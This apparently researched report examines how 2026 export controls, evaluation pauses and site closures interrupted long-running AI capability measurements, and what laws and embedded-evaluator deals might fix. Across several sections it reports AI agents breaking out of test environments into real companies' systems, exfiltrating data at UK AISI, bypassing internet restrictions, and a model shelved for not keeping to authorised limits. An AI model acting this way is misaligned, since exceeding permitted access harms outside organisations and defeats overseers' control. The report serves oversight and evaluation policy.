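Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share one underlying model. Fable 5 has strong safeguards and went on general sale, while Mythos 5 has fewer and went only to selected partners for defensive security work (ITPro, *Why the US imposed export controls on Anthropic’s Fable and Mythos models*). On June 12, three days after Fable 5's launch, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to either model. The order applied worldwide, including to Anthropic's foreign employees (law firm Mayer Brown, *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models*, 2026).

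Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) argued that the method exposed only minor flaws, which other public models could also find. Anthropic could not quickly separate foreign users from American ones, so it switched off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone. The government let it offer Mythos 5 to trusted US organisations on June 26 and lifted the controls on both models four days later, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026).

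Trackers that test only public models can also lose access suddenly. Fable 5 had been on sale for three days when access stopped. METR needs one to two weeks to measure a time horizon, so a tracker that began measuring one on launch day could not have finished.

*Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an analysis by the British defence think tank RUSI, distinguishes between access for governments, for independent evaluators and for security researchers. The June order treated foreigners in all three groups alike.

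UK AISI had tested Fable 5's safeguards before the launch, but it probably lost access afterwards. The order covered the institute's non-American staff, who make up nearly all of its workforce, unless the US department granted a licence. The British government lobbied for an exemption, but a source close to President Trump gave it "zero chance", according to The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban*. This is only indirect evidence that the institute lost access, because a licence for one government institute would have been a much smaller concession than an exemption for a whole country. Ministers do not name the models the institute can use, so they would have been unlikely to announce a loss.

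On July 25 the institute was running Mythos 5 with the model's cyber filters off, so if it lost access on June 12, the interruption lasted at most 43 days. The interruption may have continued after the order ended, since at the start of July Anthropic was still working to return Mythos 5 to more partners, including foreign ones. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, began testing Mythos 5 only in September, after months of talks, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. It is hard to tell how much of that delay the order caused.

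CAISI, which belongs to the department that issued the order, did have access during the stoppage. Anthropic reports that the center tested both Fable 5's old safeguards and the new ones Anthropic introduced to get the order lifted.

Epoch's table of record ECI scores lists Fable 5 under June, so the order left no gap in that series. But it may have made later scores harder to compare. Fable 5 came back with a stricter filter for dangerous cyber requests, and Anthropic warned that the filter would more often block harmless requests during ordinary coding. When the filter blocks a request, the weaker Opus 4.8 answers it instead. Suppose that happens on 5% of a benchmark's tasks, and that Fable 5 would succeed on 80% of those tasks and Opus 4.8 on 60%. The measured score then falls by one percentage point, although Fable 5 itself has not changed. Anthropic notifies users of each blocked request,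 so evaluators can count them.

Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that the US government also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. METR had access to GPT-5.6 Sol that June, so a restricted release does not always exclude evaluators.

### Anthropic's halt to outside cyber tests

On July 21, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and into another company's systems. On July 23, Anthropic began checking its own records and stopped all cyber evaluations, according to its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Among 141,006 test runs, it found three incidents in which Claude models had gained access to real organisations' systems. All three involved an environment run by Anthropic's testing partner Irregular.

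UK AISI nevertheless ran Mythos 5 between July 25 and July 28. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs with seven models, 43 of them with Mythos 5. Anthropic's descriptions point to a simpler explanation for this access than an exemption for state bodies from its halt.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 31, 2026) describes the halt as a pause in external cyber evaluations of *pre-release* models, which is narrower than the "all cyber evaluations" in the company's July post. Mythos 5 had launched in June, so on this description UK AISI's runs fell outside the halt. The July phrase may have meant only evaluations that Anthropic ran or commissioned. Neither post mentions an exemption for governments. When Anthropic resumed outside testing, it asked every organisation that tests pre-release models with reduced cyber safeguards to accept the same conditions,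 and that wording includes state institutes. The scope of the halt therefore probably depended on whether a model had been released, not on who was testing it.

The length of the halt is also slightly uncertain. Reuters reported that it lasted "several weeks", but Anthropic used that phrase for a separate pause in some of its riskier training. Based on the dates, the halt lasted at most 39 days. At UK AISI's estimated doubling time of 4.7 months, the length of cyber tasks that models can complete grows by about 21% in that time. Such a delay has little effect on a trend measured over years, but it can matter a great deal for a model launched during it.

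UK AISI stopped its own tests on July 28, after its security team traced unusual data leaving its systems to unauthorised actions by the agents. Within an hour the institute had ended all the runs. It also cut its own staff's access to the most capable models. No developer or foreign government had to intervene. Its test of GPT-6 Astra shows that it was working again by early September.

Anthropic still worked with at least one outside evaluator after it halted the cyber tests. METR began its 11-week study at the company on August 12, quite possibly while the tests were still on hold. Anthropic was also arranging for METR to review the incidents, with access to all the transcripts.

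### Tests resume, but under different conditions

The lasting effect on measurement comes from the rules under which the tests resumed. Anthropic now wants outside testers to run cyber evaluations without internet access by default and to check the isolation before every evaluation. It also wants them to confirm that each task has a solution, tell the model explicitly what it may and may not do, and have a monitor watch each run as it happens and end any that goes out of bounds. UK AISI is making similar changes to its cyber ranges, where it previously allowed internet access so that agents could download tools and show their full ability.

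These precautions are sensible, but they change what a score means. UK AISI found out-of-bounds actions in 10 of its 122 runs, one with GPT-5.6 Sol and nine with Mythos 5. The table shows what the scores would have been if a monitor had ended those runs and the institute had counted them all as failures.

| Model | Runs | Runs with out-of-bounds actions | Largest possible fall in success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
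| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21 percentage points |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3 percentage points |

The actual drops in score would be smaller, because some of those runs would have failed anyway. But a stricter rule would still lower Mythos 5's score much more than Sol's, and could change their order even if neither model had become less capable.

Other changes would raise scores. In some of UK AISI's runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to treat the task as having no permitted solution, and correcting such prompts should help models succeed within the rules. Nobody can work out the net effect from the rules alone, but the institute could measure it by rerunning Mythos 5 and Sol under the new conditions while both are still available, and publishing the old and new scores together.

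Without such a comparison, the series could continue on schedule and still contain a break in the summer of 2026.

### OpenAI's September pause and the model it shelved

In July, after its models attacked the AI platform Hugging Face, OpenAI had already paused the use of frontier models in its research clusters for any run that could execute code or reach the internet with tools. It fairly quickly restored a limited way to run code, then decided one workload at a time what could resume. The pause does not seem to have affected outside testers of existing models, since UK AISI was running GPT-5.6 Sol with internet access in the last week of July.

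The September pause was broader. After an agent in a training run got around internet restrictions on September 20, OpenAI said it would pause "all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use (defined broadly)" for its most capable models, according to Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). A few days later, Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which in internal tests had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do.

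OpenAI's statement explicitly covered evaluation but does not make clear whether that included evaluation by outsiders. If it did, the effect on most capability measurements would have been severe, because METR's time horizon, UK AISI's cyber ranges and many coding tests require a model to use tools. An evaluator limited to questions and answers could still have tested knowledge or mathematics, but not what an agent can do over hours of work.

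The summer pause is some reason to expect that outside testing of released models continued. METR's November update is a little more evidence because it includes GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began releasing in early September. METR must have been able to run that model with tools at some point before November 20. The update doesn't show whether METR could do so during the pause, or whether it had access to GPT-6.1 Astra.

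According to the Associated Press, OpenAI said it would resume training only when it was confident in its additional safeguards, a condition that sets no date. If the company again restores work in stages, the pause will have no single end date, and evaluators could regain access well before or after training restarts.

Because GPT-6.1 Astra was shelved, it would be missing from METR's chart of public models even if METR had tested it thoroughly. Epoch could not add the model to its index without published scores, which outsiders cannot produce without access. Developers normally publish system cards at launch, so a cancelled launch also removes the usual place for outside testers' findings. OpenAI or a tester can publish results separately, but a tester that relied on confidential access may need OpenAI's permission.

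Leaving withheld models out of a long-running safety measurement makes AI look better behaved than it is. If developers withhold the models that most often exceed their limits, a chart of released models could show steady improvement while the models inside companies become harder to control. The apparent improvement would partly reflect good decisions about what to release, but readers could easily mistake it for progress in making models safe.

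### Why the charts barely show it

The remedy for a stoppage depends on its cause. In June, Anthropic wanted to restore access but legally could not, so a stronger contract with its testers would not have helped them. If a developer prefers not to share a model, a contract or a law might solve the problem. If the test is unsafe, forcing it to continue would be wrong, and the remedy is better containment.

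These reasons can be hard to separate. Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 from UK AISI in September. Minval Politika's *Anthropic отказала Британии в доступе к новой ИИ-модели*, relaying the Financial Times, reports that some British officials suspected the US government had asked it to. Later reports of a White House request made this more plausible. Concern about the safety of the tests is a poor explanation, since Anthropic had already resumed outside cyber evaluations and gave comparable American organisations access.

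A developer could also use safety as an excuse to avoid an unwelcome test. That is unlikely in Anthropic's case, because in July and August it also briefly stopped its internal cyber evaluations and paused part of its training, which delayed work on its own models. The suspicion would be more reasonable if a company halted only the tests that outsiders run.

These cases are hard to tell apart, or even to notice, in the published series. The year's most obvious gap, in METR's time horizon, began 35 days before the June order and had other causes, but someone who saw only the chart could easily blame the export controls or the pauses. METR's updates often come weeks apart, so the 18 days of the June order could have passed without a visible delay. UK AISI publishes irregularly, so a missed month there is even harder to see.

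A newspaper revealed that Mythos 5.1 was missing from UK AISI's pre-release tests. If trackers gave a reason for each model missing from their results, such as "not yet tested", "access refused" or "testing suspended for safety", readers could tell whether a tracker was short of staff or had lost access.

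## Papers with Code: what was lost when a host closed a data source

Papers with Code, a free website that had collected AI benchmark results since 2018, closed in July 2025. Nobody has continued all of its leaderboards, whereas the stoppages of 2026 lasted days or weeks. The site gathered results that researchers had already published, so it didn't need developers' permission, but it depended on its owner, Meta, to keep it online.

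### What the site held

Each leaderboard ranked models by their scores on one dataset for a particular task, such as answering questions about a text. Entries linked to the paper that reported the score and to the authors' code if they had released it. Anyone could add or correct entries. Because the scores came from the papers, two models on the same leaderboard might have been tested under different conditions.

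Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, keeps a copy of the collection. Hugging Face's *paperswithcode Archive* gives these approximate sizes:

| Part of the collection | Entries |
|---|---|
| Papers, with abstracts | 576,000 |
| Links from papers to code | 300,000 |
| Datasets | 15,000 |
| Methods | 8,730 |
| Evaluation tables | 2,250 |

The last row probably understates the number of leaderboards. Papers with Code's *sota extractor* describes a file format whose main unit is a task, which can contain smaller tasks, so the 2,250 entries are probably tasks, and many may have several leaderboards. At most about half of the papers had a link to code, and the share is lower if some papers had more than one link.

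Older figures for the site's size still appear elsewhere. Coursera, which sells online courses, puts it at more than 18,000 papers. That number dates from 2019, when the site also had over 1,500 leaderboards, according to a social media post collected on home.social's *#papers-with-code* page. The post appears to come from the Open Research Knowledge Graph (ORKG), a project at a German national library that runs its own leaderboards.

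Researchers could use Papers with Code to find the best existing result on a task before claiming to have beaten it. Earlier editions of Stanford's AI Index also took benchmark results from the site. The 2026 edition does not list it among its seven data suppliers.

### Closure without notice

Facebook (now Meta) acquired Papers with Code in December 2019, according to Codesota's *Papers with Code* (2026). The site assured its users that it would "remain a neutral, open and free resource", but the promise did not cover how long it would operate.

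Codesota dates the closure to July 24 and 25, 2025. It offers a replacement for the site, so it has an interest in making the loss look serious, but Coursera also dates the closure to July. According to the account on home.social, users had no warning and were redirected to the project's page on GitHub, a code-sharing platform. Meta gave no public explanation at the time. About a month later, Hugging Face announced that it was building a successor with Meta and the Papers with Code team. The old address now leads to Hugging Face's Trending Papers page.

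The GitHub page was a poor substitute for the website because visitors could not search it for the best result on a task. Papers with Code kept the download files on the website's own server, not on GitHub, so the official download links would have failed if Meta had switched off that server too. A few weeks' notice would have let users save their own copies and given another organisation time to take over the leaderboards while researchers were still contributing to them.

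### What survived

Hugging Face copied the files as they stood at the end of July 2025, so its archive should contain nearly everything the site held when it closed. Hugging Face states that the archive is under the Creative Commons licence CC BY-SA 4.0, which lets anyone copy and adapt the data, even for profit, if they credit the source and share their version on the same terms. A successor therefore does not need Meta's permission.

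ORKG had made its own copy in 2021. That copy was four years out of date when Papers with Code closed, but it was held by a public institution outside Meta's control. Even if nobody had saved the later files, researchers would still have had the older results.

Coursera notes that neither the data on GitHub nor Hugging Face's archive receives new results. A leaderboard in the archive still shows the record as of July 2025, so a reader who doesn't check the date could easily conclude that progress on the task has stopped.

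Someone could still collect the missing results, since most papers published after the closure remain available. A team with enough time could update the leaderboards using axcell, software Papers with Code left behind that extracts tables and results from machine-learning papers. METR, by contrast, cannot go back and test a closed model that its developer has withdrawn.

### Which leaderboards have a successor

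Trending Papers shows which papers are getting attention and links them to their code, but it did not replace the old leaderboards. Hugging Face later added leaderboards for selected benchmarks. Hugging Face's *Leaderboards and Evaluations* says that scores published alongside a model appear on that model's page. Outsiders can download the rankings with a short program, according to Hugging Face's *Accessing Benchmark Leaderboard Data*, so a tracker could at least save regular copies.

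The new system covers fewer models. A competing project objects on home.social that a model must be publicly available on Hugging Face to appear on the new leaderboards, whereas Papers with Code accepted a result from any paper. If nobody uploads the model with the best result on a task, the new leaderboard will show a weaker result as the record. Closed commercial models are missing for the same reason. Although the objection comes from a competitor, the difference in rules is real and would break the continuity of any series that moved from the old leaderboards to the new ones.

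In 2026 Niels Rogge, who works at Hugging Face, launched a revival of Papers with Code under the same name. He uses AI agents to read papers and build leaderboards, and checks the results himself. The site has started with prominent papers. Its leaderboards include ones for COCO, a standard test of finding objects in images, and for models that turn text into numbers for search. It accepts papers whose models are not on Hugging Face. Codesota and several smaller projects also offer partial replacements.

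None of these projects has taken over the full set of leaderboards. Someone will probably keep tracking results on the best-known tests. Narrow leaderboards, where a few academic groups report results and seldom upload their models, are the most likely to have ended for good. No public list seems to match the old leaderboards with their successors, so the number without a successor is unknown.

A tracker such as the AI Index that loses a leaderboard could still chart the old results up to July 2025. To add later results, it would have to read new papers itself or switch to a source with different rules. Either would take work that Papers with Code had done for free.

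### A leaderboard that its maintainers retired

Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard ended four months earlier, in March 2025, for different reasons. The company launched it in the summer of 2023 to compare open-weight language models. Unlike Papers with Code, Hugging Face ran the tests itself, using the same software for every model. Latent Space's *Benchmarks 201*, which interviewed the lead maintainer, Clémentine Fourrier, explains that this approach is appealing because outsiders often cannot reproduce the scores that developers publish, and because a model that a company serves over the internet can change between tests.

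Fourrier says her team tested more than 11,000 models in about two years, or about 15 a day. Testing each one required computing power that Papers with Code had never needed.

The tests quickly became less useful, and in June 2024 the team replaced all of them. Hugging Face's *Performances are plateauing, let's make the leaderboard steep again* explains that models were doing too well on the old tests and that some developers had trained on datasets that included the questions. The tests also had faults. For example, the scoring for a set of school mathematics problems ignored everything after the first colon in an answer, which unfairly lowered the scores of models that wrote longer answers. The second version used six harder tests, including MMLU-Pro, a revised form of the general-knowledge test MMLU.

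The reasons for the final retirement are less clear. On March 14, 2025, the Hugging Face user burtenshaw announced that the leaderboard was "completed, retired, dead" and recommended several leaderboards that were more specialised. burtenshaw described sharing the work among many groups as more sustainable than having one company evaluate every language model. The announcement did not call the tests outdated, but that was probably part of the reason. Less than two months later, Hugging Face's co-founder Thomas Wolf said that models were doing so well on traditional benchmarks that it was becoming harder to tell which was best, as Nolan (2025) reported in Fortune.

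One user replied that the leaderboard needed only new tests every few months, and that developers now had nowhere to compare their own models independently. This user also claimed to have built one of its top-ranked models, which would be a personal reason to want it back. The objection still has some merit, because the specialised leaderboards test different abilities and cannot continue the old ranking. But new tests every few months would have kept the leaderboard running without producing a long series of comparable scores, unless the team had also rerun older models on each new set.

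The team left a good record. Hugging Face's *Open LLM Leaderboard Archive* contains about 7,260 model entries from the first version, along with separate files detailing individual models' results. Hugging Face's *OpenEvals* lists about 4,580 more from the second. The combined total of about 11,840 is consistent with the team's own, although some models may appear in both. Because the models were open, another group could run many of them on new tests, if their makers have not removed them.

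### What a successor needs

Papers with Code met most of the conditions for others to take it over. Its data were public under a licence that allowed reuse, and its format and some of its software were also open. The leaderboards still stopped because nobody had the job of reading new papers and entering their results. Others were free to continue that work, but it needed funding or volunteers.

Open code matters because a written description of a method can leave out details that change the scores. In February 2025, Hugging Face found that its software was rejecting correct answers to a mathematics test because it did not recognise their format. According to *Benchmark Leaderboards Need Footnotes, Not Just Rankings*, Hugging Face rescored 3,751 submissions and the average on that test rose by 4.66 percentage points. Some models moved more than 200 places in the overall ranking. A successor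 that wrote its own marking software could shift scores this much without noticing, and readers would mistake the shift for a change in the models.

A series needs someone to correct its old values even when it adds no new ones. The leaderboard closed the month after the correction. If someone had found the fault after the team had moved on, the wrong scores might have stayed in the archive.

The three main capability series that are still maintained would be harder to take over than Papers with Code, because each relies at least partly on private tests.

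| Series | Tasks | Code and method | What a successor would still need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch Capabilities Index | Many public benchmarks, but some with private questions | Published statistical method | New scores, and OpenAI's consent to use the private FrontierMath problems |
| METR's time horizon | Partly private | Public analysis code and testing software | The private tasks, and evaluators who can judge doubtful runs |
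| UK AISI's cyber series | Largely private | Public testing software and part of the evaluation code | The tasks, simulated networks, scoring rules and individual results |

The Epoch Capabilities Index would be the easiest to continue. Much of the work is collecting published scores, as it was at Papers with Code. A successor could leave out FrontierMath and recalculate the index for both old and new models. The values would change somewhat, but they would all be on the same scale.

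A successor to METR would need the human completion times as well as the private tasks. METR cannot simply publish those tasks, because developers could then train on them, which is how some of the Open LLM Leaderboard's tests lost their value. METR could instead leave a sealed copy with another trusted institution, which would open it only if METR closed.

UK AISI's series would be the hardest for outsiders to continue. A government that closed the institute could move the tasks and records to another department, but it would have good reason not to publish them, because some could help attackers. If it kept them secret and assigned nobody to run the tasks, the series would end.

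## Laws, commitments and funding proposals meant to make access and money harder to withdraw

In 2026 governments and developers adopted measures that make access to models harder to refuse, which could prevent interruptions to long-running measurements. These include new enforcement powers in the European Union, an audit law in Illinois, and promises by Anthropic and OpenAI to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. Proposals for steadier funding have made less progress.

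Most of these measures serve to check whether a company acts safely, which is a different job from measuring AI progress.

### What an audit leaves out

A measurement series requires running the same test on every leading company's models at regular intervals and publishing the results, whereas an audit checks one company against a standard.

Suppose two developers each promise to test their new models' hacking ability. One uses 40 short tasks and adds safeguards if a model solves half of them. The other uses a simulated network and adds safeguards if a model gets through 20 steps. An auditor could confirm that both had kept their promises, but readers still couldn't tell which model was better at hacking. If one developer switched to a better test the next year, the auditor would probably approve, but the new results would not be comparable with the old ones.

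Developers have mostly described outside testing as a kind of audit. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) presents third-party assessments as a way to confirm the company's safety claims or add evidence for them.

Assessments of a whole company are also harder to repeat than tests of a single model. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, explains in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that results vary for more reasons when evaluators test a larger system rather than a model, and for still more when they test several agents working together. An evaluator with wider access may therefore learn more about one company but get results that are harder to compare from year to year.

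### The EU can demand a model

On August 2, 2026, the European Commission gained the power to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of tasks. The rules apply to any company that offers such a model in the EU, wherever it is headquartered, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.

Article 91 of the Act lets the Commission request documents and information. Article 92 lets the Commission's AI Office evaluate a model if those documents do not settle whether its provider complies with the law, or to investigate systemic risks, particularly after a warning from the Act's panel of independent scientists. The Commission can appoint outside experts to do the evaluation and can request access to the model through an API or other technical means, including source code. Article 93 lets the Commission demand fixes or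 restrict a model's sale.

A company that refuses can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, the maximum is €300 million. No voluntary agreement with UK AISI or CAISI carries a comparable penalty.

The powers suit an investigation better than long-running measurement. Article 92 does not list routine measurement as a reason to evaluate a model, and it sets no schedule for evaluations. The Commission could appoint experts from an organisation that tracks AI progress, but the Act obliges officials to protect trade secrets, so the public might never see the scores. Like a British statute, the Act would probably not apply to a model that only American organisations can use, such as Mythos 5.1.

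The European Commission's AI Office also prefers technical discussions with developers and uses its formal powers only if those are not sufficient. The Commission does not seem to have announced a formal evaluation under Article 92 so far. The Digital SME Alliance, which represents small technology companies, complained that Europe had stayed silent about July's autonomous intrusion, according to Tech Policy Press' *Brussels gains new AI Act enforcement powers as autonomous AI tests regulators*. The complaint is partly unfair, because the intrusion happened before the Commission could impose fines.

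The EU AI Office's limited staff may be another reason for caution. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report in which the organisation Pour Demain found the office's projected staffing and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

The voluntary Code of Practice, which companies can sign to help show that they comply with the Act, is more useful to trackers. Signatories promise to have qualified independent evaluators test their most capable models, unless a model is similar to one already judged safe or the company cannot find suitable evaluators. They also promise to give an adequate number of outside evaluators free access after a model's release, including to the versions with the fewest safeguards. A tracker with this access could test each new model without buying tokens. But developers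 select the evaluators, "adequate" is open to interpretation, and Meta declined to sign the code in 2025.

### Yearly audits in Illinois, voluntary ones in California

Illinois is the first American state to require independent audits of large AI developers. Its law, SB 315, applies to companies with annual revenue of at least $500 million whose models exceed certain compute thresholds (Tech Jack Solutions, 2026). Each company must hire an auditor every year, starting on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after it first qualifies, whichever is later. California and New York have no such requirement (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026).

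The auditor checks whether a developer complies with the law's rules on its safety framework, the document describing how the developer manages catastrophic risks. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) adds that the audit also covers the developer's internal controls and that the auditor needs technical expertise in AI safety. According to Wilson Sonsini, the developer must give the auditor everything reasonably necessary, including unredacted versions of documents it published with redactions. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) says the auditor's report must describe any failure to comply and make recommendations.

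This gives Illinois a fixed interval between audits, coverage of every large developer and rules on publishing the reports, all of which a measurement series needs. Illinois still lacks a common test, so an auditor could complete an audit by reading records and interviewing staff, without running a benchmark.

Another part of the law may be more useful to trackers. It requires developers to summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and how far outside evaluators took part, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The summaries must be machine-readable, so a tracker could collect them automatically. They might fill some of the blanks that Stanford's AI Index team found in developers' safety results. Developers would still choose their own tests, but a tracker could at least count how many models had outside testing each year.

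California has focused on who audits AI. Governor Gavin Newsom signed two bills, according to CIO Dive. SB 813, which takes effect on January 1, sets up a voluntary system in which independent verification organisations assess AI models. Senator McNerney's office says these organisations will have to show appropriate expertise. AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors, with standards for their independence and transparency.

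The registry may have little effect on the largest developers at first. In a 2025 analysis of AB 1405, the California Legislature defined a "covered audit" as one that a state statute requires, and California does not require frontier developers to hire auditors. If the final law kept that definition, the registry would become more important only when another law imposed that requirement. Neither bill gives a tracker the right to test a model, though both could increase the number of qualified auditors.

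### Evaluators inside Anthropic

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised on September 12 to admit embedded evaluators, who are outside assessors with ongoing access inside a developer rather than access for a single launch. OpenAI's Sam Altman said his company would do the same.

Anthropic gave six METR employees company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk teams. They have no access to customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes about risks, incidents and company practices. It can require redactions in narrow categories agreed in advance, but METR may say publicly whether it thinks the redactions were justified.

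Anthropic is developing three levels of access for outside evaluators, and only METR has the highest. Evaluators at the middle level can publish without approval, subject to redactions they can dispute. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological threats, is at the lowest level. It is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report and needs the company's approval to publish. Anthropic has said it will consider giving SecureBio wider rights after the review.

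Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) lists four conditions that Anthropic thinks outside evaluators should meet: expertise, economic and operational independence, sufficient access, and freedom to publish without prior restraint. SecureBio's current terms do not meet the last condition.

Anthropic announced in September that the consulting company Accenture would be an embedded evaluator, but Accenture's independence is doubtful. The two companies already had a partnership to train 30,000 people on Claude so they could help clients use it, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic To Embed Accenture Evaluators To Test AI Safety*. Anthropic is also paying for the evaluation. AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports that on the day of the announcement, more than 100 AI researchers published a letter arguing that embedded evaluators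 should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. Accenture does not meet that standard. It may still find faults that Anthropic missed, but it has more to lose than METR from publishing them.

Critics also question METR's independence. AFP reports that one of them, David Sacks, objects to its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. METR pays for its own work at Anthropic, so the company cannot punish an unwelcome result by withholding a fee, but it could still end METR's access.

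### Four pilots at OpenAI

OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on November 16 and links these agreements to the White House accord of September 29, in which six technology companies promised to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator". The accord is voluntary and left open who would pay the evaluators, what they could see and how they would report, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia also signed the accord, but it is less clear whom they will appoint.

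The four agreements differ considerably. Apollo Research will have a team of six inside OpenAI for four months to examine whether models could secretly work against their developers' intentions, and whether OpenAI would notice. Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information, including evidence behind its conclusions, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how redactions affect what readers can check.

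Under an unusual restriction, Apollo can publish what it learns from conversations with employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or there is independent proof of the same finding. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may disclose the refusal. Employees may be cautious about talking anyway. In October OpenAI dismissed three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information, and CNBC reports that two of them think the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this.

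METR will study misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, though OpenAI acknowledges that METR had proposed a broader survey. Transluce, a nonprofit evaluator, will spend six weeks checking the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests, and a longer study is planned for early 2027. Transluce cannot publish results on models that OpenAI uses only internally. Goodfire, which analyses the inner workings of models, will work mainly for OpenAI's researchers and publish some findings.

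The blogger Zvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the terms fall well short of Altman's promise. The pilots are short, the assessors cannot read OpenAI's internal chat, and none of them will check whether the company follows its own safety commitments. This criticism is fair, judging by the published terms. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI describes the agreements as a first phase, with further "embedded engagements" to come in the longer term. Those might give assessors wider access.

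### Which measures could support a series

| Measure | Who gets access, and to what | How often | Publication | Who pays | What a series would still need |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | The Commission or its experts; models offered in the EU | When the Commission sees a reason | At the Commission's discretion, within confidentiality rules | EU budget | A schedule and a duty to publish |
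| EU Code of Practice | Evaluators the developer selects; its most capable models | Around and after each release | Depends on the agreement | Developers give free access after release | A common test |
| Illinois SB 315 | An auditor the developer hires; documents and controls | Yearly from 2028 | The law sets rules for the audit report | The developer | A common test |
| METR at Anthropic | Six METR staff; internal models and records | Standing access | METR decides, subject to narrow redactions | METR | Similar access at other companies |
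| OpenAI's pilots | Four organisations; selected models and records | Once so far, for weeks or months | Differs by assessor | METR takes no payment; OpenAI supplies computing to some assessors | Repetition and a common test |

The Code of Practice and METR's place at Anthropic come closest to making access hard to withdraw. Free access to models after release would help METR's public time-horizon series. Standing access would let METR repeat its estimate of Anthropic's acceleration every few months, though an estimate from one company would be little evidence about the industry.

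METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covered four companies, but METR tried not to invite obvious comparisons between them. One reader noted in a comment that, according to a footnote, companies could silently leave the process at any time. The company that would look worst in a comparison has the strongest reason to leave, so an evaluator that relies on voluntary participation may have to choose between publishing a useful ranking and keeping every company involved.

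A law could remove that choice. Illinois could require every auditor to run the same short set of tests on each developer's best released model and publish the scores. The state would also have to keep the scores comparable from year to year. This would be a modest addition to an audit that companies must pay for anyway.

Developers can also publish their own series. Zvi reports that OpenAI recently released data showing how its models' perplexity, a measure of how well they predict text, has changed over time. Such data can cover models that outsiders have never seen, but OpenAI can stop publishing it at any time.

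### Security, secrets and cost

Developers have a good security argument that more outside testing of models with reduced safeguards would create more chances for models to go beyond the limits of a test. On August 4, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that two outside testing partners had found incidents in which its models did this. It blamed a combination of test settings, controls and the models' growing abilities.

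Keeping the tests in-house would not remove the danger, since OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal evaluation. Embedded evaluators are a compromise because they can work on the developer's systems under its security controls. But an organization running a long-term series would have to bring its private tasks into the company, which might then train on them, as critics feared with FrontierMath.

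Trade secrets are harder to deal with. Reuters reported in October that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought considerable control over what outside reviewers could publish. A person familiar with earlier negotiations told Reuters that the information companies most want to protect can also be relevant to a model's risks. To address this, METR proposed private interviews with staff, timely publication, and disclosure of any redactions or limits on access.

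The objection is stronger for training compute than for scores on a fixed test. A score reveals little about how a company built its model, and a tracker could wait until the model's release to publish it. But Anthropic counts information about computing and training as commercially sensitive, so even full access for METR would probably not add new compute values to Epoch AI's public database.

Qualified evaluators are scarce, which should limit audits more than cost does. The trade group CCIA has argued that no credible system of independent auditors exists yet, according to Tech Jack Solutions. If an audit cost $1 million, that would be 0.2% of the revenue of the smallest company that Illinois covers. Some of the qualified evaluators already maintain the public series. If METR still has about 30 employees, the six at Anthropic are a fifth of its staff, and a surge in audits could slow the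 time-horizon series unless METR hires more people.

### Who would pay

The largest new commitment goes to a commercial evaluator. Anthropic said in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that it and Accenture each expected to invest at least $1 billion over five years. Anthropic's share averages at least $200 million a year, or 40 times what Epoch AI spent in 2025, but none of it has to go to public measurements.

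Anthropic itself wants money for evaluation to come from pooled or government sources in the long run. ANI's *Anthropic partners with Accenture on embedded evaluation* traces this idea to the company's Advanced AI Framework of June 2026. In a pooled fund, several companies or donors would pay in and a separate board would choose the recipients. If five companies paid equal shares and one left, the fund would lose 20% of its income. Epoch, by comparison, gets about 96% of its large listed donations from one source. The main objection is that companies could still leave together in a slump, or influence the board by threatening to leave. METR, which refuses money from AI companies, would also have to decide whether to accept it through a pool.

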